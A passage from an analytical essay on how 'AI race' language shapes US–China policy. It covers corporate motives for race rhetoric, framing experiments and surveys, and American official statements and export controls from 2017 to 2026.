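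One motive for race language was money. According to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

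The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Warnings about China may have contributed, but AI was also improving quickly, and the Pentagon would probably have wanted more of it anyway. Companies used the same language with investors. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China".

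Another motive was to avoid regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave beating China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

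The law professor Gilad Abiri calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. It rests on the argument that a state needs to get ahead and lock in its lead, so every month of extra speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri thinks this reasoning fails even if national security is all that matters. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a state that gives up its safety rules for speed permanently loses them in exchange for a lead that lasts only a few months. Well-designed rules may also slow development less than companies claim, because they make it clearer who is liable when something goes wrong.

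Abiri's article is a legal argument and does not measure how much the race story contributed to any decision. Two prominent cases suggest that the story's influence is limited. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without the ban, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That vote is a counterexample to a remark by Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research institute New America, who told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

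Companies have used both framings to argue against rules that would cost them money. The table gives examples and each company's interest in the outcome.

| Who | Argument | Rule at issue | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz | China might win "global dominance" | Opposed AI safety regulation | Invests in AI companies |
| Meta (then Facebook), 2018 | Chinese companies would overtake American ones | Opposed limits on facial recognition | Sells products that use AI |
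| Nvidia | America wins by selling its technology to the world | Opposed export controls | Sells chips |
| Anthropic | China could overtake the US economically and militarily | Supported export controls | Competes with Chinese developers |

Anthropic's position suggests that talk of dominance does not always lead to deregulation. A company or government that thinks AI could decide who rules the world has reason to want some strict rules, at least for the other side. The two framings therefore seem to differ mainly in which rules they undermine. Talk of dominance works against domestic safety rules but in favour of export controls, while talk of market share works against both.

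The market-share framing may not leave more room for safety, because companies also cite commercial competition when they oppose regulation. Nvidia argued that export controls would help a foreign competitor, and Zuckerberg said the same of limits on facial recognition. Companies would also have other arguments against regulation if race language disappeared from public debate. Irish Tech News describes a study of 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which found 249 signs of companies capturing the regulatory process. Among the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are "red tape".

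People can benefit from an argument and still sincerely believe it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds a deep conviction in Altman's and Amodei's early writings that AI is a winner-take-all contest, but argues that investors and defence companies mostly follow their profits. Critics of the race also have funders. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. It has funded work at CSET and RAND and is Transformer's main funder.

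### How talk of a race could cause one

Many critics of race language claim that it can bring about the race it describes. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from those of an actual race. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Talk alone could make it harder for researchers and governments to cooperate, and could start a race.

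Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and is still largely one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story is in the West. The actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The danger is that Beijing will come to believe the story. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. Palladium raises the possibility that China would act pre-emptively if it took talk of Western domination seriously, in which case such talk would also threaten crisis stability.

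According to this argument, race language creates a feedback loop. When American leaders say there is a race, Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, so they speed up their own programme. Americans then take the faster Chinese progress as proof that they were right.

How much damage the loop does depends on how strongly each side reacts. In a simple version of the arms-race model that Lewis Fry Richardson developed in the 1930s, each country adds *k* units of effort for every extra unit its rival adds. If a false alarm leads one of them to add a single unit, the two together eventually add

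1 / (1 − *k*).

At *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, so the rival's reactions double the original mistake. At *k* = 0.9 the total is 10, and if *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit in the model. Nobody has measured *k* for AI, but the model implies that a careless speech could matter a great deal between two very jumpy governments and hardly at all between two calm ones.

There is some evidence of a loop in how the two countries discussed DeepSeek. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) summarise their study *AI is Discursive, AI is Material*, which compared four bodies of text from the months after R1's release. Two were official, from the US government and the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and two came from the public, on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

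DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had made less capable so that it could legally sell it to China. American officials wrote about the chip as a leak in export controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet's writers argued that the controls had failed and had pushed Chinese companies to innovate on their own. Washington therefore had a reason for more controls and Beijing for more self-reliance, and each could cite the other's response as further proof that it was right.

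The public conversations were different. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu were proud of DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Liu and Widder conclude that technology enthusiasts in both countries know that the race is partly a story. But people who post about AI chips are not typical of the public, and neither group makes policy.

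Language was only part of this loop. Xinhuanet was responding to actual restrictions on chips, and it would have made much the same complaint even if American officials had announced them calmly. Liu and Widder accept this, since their theory is that talk and hardware reinforce each other. Talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. But if most of the effect comes from the restrictions, changing the language alone would achieve little.

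People can also feel compelled to compete when they aren't thinking about states. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates part of a widely read blog post from September 2026 in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote about working on AI that would soon replace him. Liu reasoned that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. One blog post is weak evidence, but it illustrates how one person can feel both commercial pressure and a fear of foreign dominance.

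If the self-fulfilling argument is right, it is a reason to stop talking about a race for dominance, but not yet a reason to talk about market share instead. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for alternative framings that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress, which are closer to the shared-risk framing than to the market-share one. Framing AI competition as a contest for customers can also be self-fulfilling. A government that thinks its rival is trying to capture the world market may subsidise its own companies, and the rival will then see a subsidised competitor.

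### Giving the same game two names

Unlike text studies, experiments can show whether wording causes a change in behavior, because the researcher decides at random who sees which words. In the best-known experiment, which did not concern AI, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money (*The Name of the Game*). They told some students that it was called the Community Game and others that it was called the Wall Street Game, but kept the rules and payments identical. In the first round, about two-thirds of the Community Game players cooperated, compared with about one-third of the Wall Street Game players.

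Advisers in the students' halls of residence had picked students they thought especially likely to cooperate or defect. Their predictions were almost useless, and the game's name mattered far more than the advisers had expected. In a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their flight instructors, the name also had more effect than predicted, so the result isn't limited to undergraduates.

Each experiment had only a few dozen players. If 25 people play under each name, a gap of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 59 points.

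*Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) also found more cooperation when a game was called the Community Game than when it was called the Stock Market Game. But the difference vanished when one player could see the other's move before choosing, and when only one player had a choice to make. If the friendly name had made people kinder, it should have increased cooperation in those versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name changes what people expect the other player to do.

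Suppose a label led a state to put the chance that its rival would hold back at two-thirds instead of one-third, as the names might have done for the students. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, that would reverse the state's decision if it needed to be 50 per cent confident, but not if 11 per cent were enough.

The result also suggests that language should matter least where governments can see what the other is doing, as with export rules, chip factories and larger data centres. In those areas they are more like the players who could see the other's move. Language probably matters more when the important work is hidden, as it is inside an AI laboratory. But governments have good reason to distrust reassuring language about secret work. The students had no such reason to distrust the name, because it came from the experimenter rather than the other player.

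In both sets of experiments, the commercial name reduced cooperation. An older study comes a little closer to comparing markets with international politics. Eiser and Bhavnani (1974), in *The Effect of Situational Meaning on the Behaviour of Subjects in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, told some players that the game simulated economic bargaining and others that it simulated international negotiation. The second group cooperated more.

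These studies do not show that the market-share framing makes conflict more likely. They compared commercial language with friendly alternatives, "community" and "negotiation", whereas an advocate of the market-share framing is comparing it with a race for dominance. No one in the studies played an "Arms Race Game". Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is also more like undercutting a competitor than bombing a data centre. Still, people apparently take commercial language as permission to look after themselves, which may be tolerable when they are arguing about prices but is unhelpful when they are deciding how much safety testing to do.

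Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked a sample of Americans about trade policies and randomly varied which countries gained or lost. Respondents preferred policies that helped Americans, but some of those who saw countries as competing with each other liked a policy more if the trading partner lost by it than if both countries gained. This is the concern for relative gains that Grieco described, and it appeared in questions about trade that did not mention weapons. A leader who talks about "winning" market share from China may encourage this concern.

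### Metaphors of war and race

Psychologists have tested how metaphors such as "race" and "war" affect people's opinions. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave about 3,000 Americans a short news article on cutting carbon emissions. One version described a war against climate change, another described a race against it, and a third used neither metaphor. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version and were more willing to change their own behaviour. The differences were small.

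If this carries over to AI, "race" is the milder of the two words, and critics who treat "race" and "arms race" as interchangeable may be missing a difference. But it may not carry over, because the opponent in a race with China is another country, whereas countries are unlikely to feel threatened when another joins the war on climate change. Urgency is also what worries people who fear a rushed build-up.

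Studies of metaphor have also produced conflicting results. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that people who read a description of crime as a "beast" attacking a city were more likely to want tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments with similar material and found no such effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied with further studies that did find one. A single word can probably shift opinion slightly, at least on a question about which people have no firm view. Heads of government may well lack firm views about AI, but unlike the participants in these experiments, they seldom make decisions after reading one paragraph.

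### Testing messages about a US–China arms race

The experiment that bears most directly on the subject is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. In June 2018 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them. All the respondents in the experiment read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three further messages:

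- a nationalist message, in which military and technology leaders wanted much more investment to stay ahead, and a leaked memo compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project
- a message about the risk that an arms race could lead to war or other extreme dangers
- a message about the common humanity of Americans and Chinese

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

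On average, people agreed weakly with both statements, and most of the messages barely changed that. The exception was the message about the risks, which reduced agreement with more military investment by about a quarter. The nationalist message, which is close to a pure example of the strategic-advantage framing, had no clear effect, and neither did the appeal to common humanity.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look. With about 500 people in each group, a study of this kind would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.18 standard deviations, and reading a single paragraph often has a smaller effect than that. The control group had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment tested the effect of adding nationalist language to race language, not the effect of race language by itself. The answers also date from 2018, when few respondents had used anything like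 a modern chatbot.

Even so, the only message that changed people's views was about a danger to both countries, so the shared-risk framing has the best experimental support of any here. Zhang and Dafoe did not test a message about selling chips or winning customers.

A later survey suggests that years of race talk did not persuade Americans to want rapid AI development. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, questioned 400 registered voters and 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. More than half of each group wanted treaties and international bodies to manage the risks of advanced AI. Only about 26 per cent of the voters and 15 per cent of the researchers would have trusted technology companies to manage them. The voters wanted slower development than the researchers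 did. Because everyone answered the same questions, the survey does not measure the effect of wording, but it does suggest that the race story has persuaded officials and companies more than voters.

### Playing out a race

Role-play puts people in a position closer to a leader's. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as AI becomes more powerful.

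The facilitators observed that races tended to destabilise the game and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, since a lead is worth less if a rival can steal it, and unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game. Companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, which is a problem for any theory that gives each country a single framing.

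This evidence is richer than a survey answer but much less controlled. The facilitators reported patterns they remembered and had noted, and they did not assign some groups to a market contest and others to a contest for dominance. The designers also decided how powerful and dangerous AI would become, and a game built on the expectation of transformative AI will tend to produce its problems. Players also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake.

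Wording probably has some effect on leaders too, although these studies tested students, survey respondents and players rather than presidents. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume.

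Leaders differ from experimental participants mostly in their situation. They have advisers who disagree with each other, secret intelligence, and months to reconsider. They hear both framings constantly, often from people who want something from them, while a participant usually sees one message and answers a minute later. A president also chooses his own words, often to suit a policy he has already decided on, whereas an experiment is useful because participants don't choose the wording they see.

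### The missing comparison

Researchers could test the two framings directly by telling one group that an event, such as the release of a strong Chinese model, was a loss of customers, and telling another that the same event was a step towards Chinese dominance. A third group would read a plain account, so that researchers could tell whether one version calmed people or the other alarmed them. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group, which a commercial polling company could easily recruit.

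The choice of questions would matter more than the sample. Researchers would need to measure separately the support for sabotaging a rival's data centres, for faster spending and for domestic safety rules, because a framing could easily improve one while making another worse. Judging by the games with commercial names, market language might make people less willing to accept burdensome precautions even if it made them less willing to attack. The researchers would also need to ask what respondents expected the other country to do, because Ellingsen and colleagues found the effect of a game's name in players' expectations of each other.

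Experiments would also need Chinese respondents, because the argument for the market-share framing depends on how the Chinese government interprets what American officials say, which an experiment on Americans cannot test. Respondents in China could read about the same American policy, such as a limit on chip sales, with either a commercial or a military justification, and then say what they thought the United States was trying to achieve. If the justification made no difference to their answers, American officials would have little to gain abroad from changing their language unless they also changed the policy.

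## American official statements, 2017 to January 2025

The idea of an AI race with China took hold in Washington in 2017, several years before officials there worried much about AGI. At first they wanted to lead for familiar reasons, such as better weapons and a stronger economy. By January 2025 some of them apparently believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other, but they rarely said so in public. Only one official body openly called for a race to AGI, and its role was limited to advising Congress.

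### From China's plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence noticed immediately. Transformer cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS suggested the new contest might matter even more than the space race. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

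Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence act for 2019, and the commission published a 756-page report in March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, chaired the commission. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, he and the vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China, which hoped to overtake the United States within a decade. They feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future wars and that China would spread its surveillance methods abroad.

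The letter does not mention AGI. It describes AI as "diffusing rapidly" beyond the superpowers, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting monopoly. Schmidt and Work wanted the United States to win a long competition in which both sides would have AI.

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies, as its policy had been. In foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he said, the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022).

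The change matters for arms-race stability. A government that wants to be two generations ahead can relax once it is, and can let its rival advance as long as the gap stays the same. If it wants the largest possible lead, it never reaches that point, and any progress by the rival is a reason for new restrictions. Sullivan also said sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could weaken an adversary's army over time, and Chinese officials could easily have concluded that he had their army in mind too.

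But most of the speech was about investment, immigration and alliances. Sullivan mentioned AI only briefly, as one of several computing technologies, and said leadership in biotechnology and clean energy was just as much a matter of national security.

Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, justified the restrictions in the press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) by saying that China was using such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The release mentions China's goal for 2030 but not AGI.

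These reasons were narrower than the policy, since the controls applied to all of China, not only its armed forces. Officials also linked the controls to Sullivan's broader goal. At a public briefing six days after the announcement, the bureau repeated his phrase about the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

### Three beliefs about AGI

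OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls. Transformer reports that senior officials then became increasingly concerned about AGI, and that the belief spread in Washington that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first.

The case for withholding chips almost regardless of the consequences assumes that AGI is only a few years away, that its take-off will be sudden, and that the leader could use its advantage to dominate others. If AGI is that close, the controls need to work for only a few years, but if it were decades away, China would have time to build its own chip industry and the controls would give it a reason to do so. Without a sudden take-off, a lead of a few months would not become overwhelming. And if the leader could not dominate anyone, the United States would lose money and prestige by finishing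 second, but not its security.

Someone can find each belief fairly likely and still doubt that all three are true. If an official gave the first belief an 80 per cent chance, and each of the others an 80 per cent chance if the ones before it were true, the chance of all three being true would be about 51 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 12.5 per cent. Even a 12.5 per cent chance might justify expensive precautions, given the stakes, but the same reasoning applies to unlikely disasters that a race could cause, including war and loss of control.

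The timing makes it hard to say how much these beliefs explain. They spread after the first controls, so they better explain why Washington kept and extended the policy than why it began. But some people involved in 2022 had thought about very advanced AI for years. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls to a small group with links to CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Sullivan held a planning exercise in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might go, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Officials were therefore considering AGI in private, though they left it out of their public explanations.

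### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Two essays from 2024 set out the argument much more fully than any official did. The first was "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes its main claims. He extrapolated from recent progress and found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected that AI systems would then take over AI research, so a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far better than people.

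Aschenbrenner expected the military consequences to follow within years. Superhuman hacking and huge swarms of drones would outclass older armed forces, while better sensors and robot factories would let the leading country build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concluded that the advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear-armed state, the claim Fearon disputes. He also took China seriously as a competitor, so he wanted the United States to spend about a trillion dollars on computing and electricity.

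Aschenbrenner wrote that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer Beijing a deal rather than use this advantage to conquer China. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology. He hoped this would prevent a last desperate Chinese attempt to sabotage the American project.

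The plan's weakness is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. China would have to trust a promise from a country that was about to become strong enough to break it. Beijing would also learn that it was losing before it received the offer, and an attack would be most tempting in that interval. A binding offer made much earlier might work better, but it would appeal less to a government that still hoped to win.

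Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente strategy", which it credited to a draft from RAND. A coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals advanced chips. It would then combine military strength with an offer to share AI's economic benefits. Amodei's aim was largely defensive, as he wanted democracies to be too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage. He thought the democracies might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", and he described the best outcome as an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

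Amodei's coalition might look less threatening than a single dominant state because other countries could join it and share the benefits, but its terms look harder for Beijing to accept than Aschenbrenner's. According to Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would have to become liberal democracies to receive the benefits, or else face a superior military. The Chinese Communist Party would have to give up power to accept these terms, so it might regard an American victory as a threat to its survival even if the United States never attacked.

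Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner had a commercial interest in what he recommended, because he started an investment fund that backs energy, chip and data-centre companies. Neither essay can have caused the 2022 controls, but both may have made the later policies easier to defend.

### The last months of the Biden administration

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the first American strategy on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to use AI. Sullivan's 2022 goal, which he had applied to chips, now extended to AI itself. Brainard (2024) said in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be "vital"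 for national security.

Sullivan presented the strategy in a speech the same day, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said that some experts expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with new capabilities building on earlier ones, possibly well before 2030. Others thought that progress had slowed or soon would, and that putting existing AI to use would therefore matter most. He did not take a side, because his job was to prepare for both possibilities.

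Sullivan said he feared that the United States might have the best AI models and still lose its military advantage if its rivals put theirs to use faster. This differs from Aschenbrenner's worry that whoever builds the best AI wins. Sullivan also rejected the idea that safety rules would slow the country down, comparing them to early railway standards, which let trains run faster because people trusted them. He shows that an official can talk about beating China and still argue for safety testing, though the memorandum set up only voluntary testing of new models.

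The speech also contained a good deal of the market-share framing. Sullivan said American companies were competing directly with Huawei to supply digital services abroad, and that Washington wanted to be the "technology partner of choice" for other countries. The Trump administration later made this existing goal much more prominent.

The most explicit call for a race came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task, which most researchers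 call superintelligence.

The commission gave little detail about how the programme would work or why it was necessary. Martina and Tong (2024) reported in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that it offered no specific investment strategy. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told them that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power. That is true of many technologies, and it is far from enough to show that AGI would bring dominance.

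In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. American analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles before 1961. The assumption is prudent when a rival is secretive, but it means that no evidence could show the race was unnecessary.

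When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. His answer left open whether anyone could control it.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. It also restricted exports of the *weights* of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model.

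The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule partly by the military and intelligence uses of advanced AI. It also warned that AI could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, which is a danger to China as well. The rule was also meant to give trusted countries access to American chips for medicine, education and farming. It therefore drew on all three framings, and in practice it came close to Leicht's hybrid of selling to friends while shutting out the rival. The rule had little time to work before the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

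The table compares what several of these texts say about the three beliefs, with Aschenbrenner's essay in the last row.

| Text | Is AGI near? | Could progress be sudden? | What would a lead bring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Work, 2021 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Prosperity, security and protection of democratic values |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Economic and military strength |
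| Press release on chip controls, October 2022 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Less Chinese military use of advanced chips |
| Sullivan, October 2024 | Experts disagree about the pace of AI | Possibly | A military and intelligence advantage |
| Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | No date given | Not mentioned | "U.S. AGI leadership" |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Plausibly by 2027 | Yes | Victory even over nuclear-armed rivals |

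None of the official texts in the table states all three beliefs. If the beliefs drove the policy, they did so mostly through what officials said to each other.

### Talks with China

The Biden administration also treated AI as a danger it shared with China. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risk, and experts from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan called the meeting "candid and constructive" and said such talks could help correct misperceptions. China also co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations. In Beijing in August 2024, Sullivan said the two sides were working towards a second round of talks (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

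In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security, though he concedes that it may sound easy to agree on. The agreement addresses a real risk to crisis stability, which is that a frightened state might delegate launch decisions to machines. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI choose targets or warn of an attack, and a mistaken warning might lead a human to make the wrong decision.

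Officials also insisted that their economic aims were limited. Sullivan said in Beijing that Washington would protect its technology "without unduly limiting trade or investment". He called the policy "small yard, high fence". The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) explains that this meant strong protection for a small number of technologies. These assurances probably reassured Beijing less than he hoped. Sullivan had himself described computing as a "force multiplier" for other technologies, so restricting advanced chips could hold back much of the Chinese economy.

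Sullivan believed the United States could compete with China and still talk to it. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he later summed up the policy as "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to prevent a conflict, and said he thought this could work even with very powerful AI. The Geneva talks, held 19 months after the chip controls, are some evidence for his view, but weaker evidence about whether talks would survive if one side seemed about to win.

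### What officials said in private

The best-known evidence of what officials privately believed is Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published two days before Biden left office. It reported that Biden's top officials came back to China in every background conversation. According to the article, they also worried about AI causing misinformation and job losses, but they had calculated every move to stop China from beating the United States in AI. The article paraphrased their view as "Nothing else matters."

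That sentence is the reporters' summary of what several unnamed people told them, and the word "basically" shows that the summary is loose. (Transformer's account omits the word.) The sentence also leaves unclear why those officials thought losing would be so bad. They may have expected AGI to bring lasting dominance, or had the more ordinary military fears they expressed in public.

Sullivan was less single-minded in his own interview for the same article. He urged Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI. He also recalled the investor Marc Andreessen telling him that a national security adviser should want the world's AI applications to run on "American rails", and called this "a very fair point". A few days earlier, a reporter had asked him for the greatest threat to national security, and he named the speed of AI rather than China or Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's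 *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

Officials had reasons to shade what they said in both official statements and background conversations. The Commerce Department had to justify its controls on national security or foreign policy grounds, and existing military uses were easier to defend than a forecast about AGI. Diplomats did not want to tell Beijing that they hoped to dominate it. In background conversations, officials about to leave office had reason to sound tough on China and to influence their successors. Sullivan's later interviews may also make the policy look more coherent than it was.

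The Biden administration's actions help show what its officials believed, but they do not settle the question. A government convinced that AGI was imminent and would decide everything would probably have started its own crash programme, and Biden's did not. A government worried only about existing weapons would have had less reason to seek the largest possible lead or to require licences for chip exports worldwide. Most likely, senior officials thought a decisive breakthrough was possible, disagreed about how likely it was, and saw the controls as insurance. Chinese officials could see the controls and read that Washington wanted as large a lead as possible, but they could not see the doubts behind the policy.

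## American official statements, 2025 to 2026

President Trump's officials spoke of an AI race far more freely than President Biden's had. For part of 2025, some described it as a race for customers while still warning about military power, often in the same speech. In 2026 they also began to talk about dangers the United States shared with China, and AI came up at three meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping in six months.

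### The AI Action Plan and the 80 per cent test

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, science adviser Michael Kratsios and David Sacks signed the plan, which begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. That January, Trump had issued an order making it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global AI dominance.

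America's AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It presents other countries' use of American technology, rather than a single invention, as the source of power. The plan calls for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres, and exports of the whole AI stack to friendly countries, which might otherwise buy from America's rivals. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the chip controls against adversaries. A reader in Beijing could easily find both the market-share and strategic-advantage framings in the plan.

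Six weeks earlier, at a conference in Washington on 10 June, Sacks had proposed a way to measure victory. MeriTalk reported him as saying that the United States would have won if American technology made up, say, 80 per cent of the world's computing power in five years. He argued that technology companies win by getting other people to adopt their products, whereas officials in Washington prefer to restrict and control. He complained that diffusion had become "a dirty word" under Biden's diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had just rescinded.

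Eighty per cent is a demanding target. If China had 15 per cent of the world's computing power and used only its own chips, American technology would need 94 per cent of the market everywhere else to reach it. If China had 25 per cent, the United States could not reach 80 per cent without selling to China. Sacks also said that he did not want advanced chips going to adversaries and that he wanted a large gap in computing power between the two countries, aims that are hard to combine with the 80 per cent target.

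The target also leaves all other suppliers, including China's, with a fifth of the market. Two rivals can share a market on those terms, but the smaller one may see little difference between that and being dominated. Sacks gave Chinese officials another reason for suspicion in the same speech by saying that losing the race would "alter the balance of power" and have a big effect on the military.

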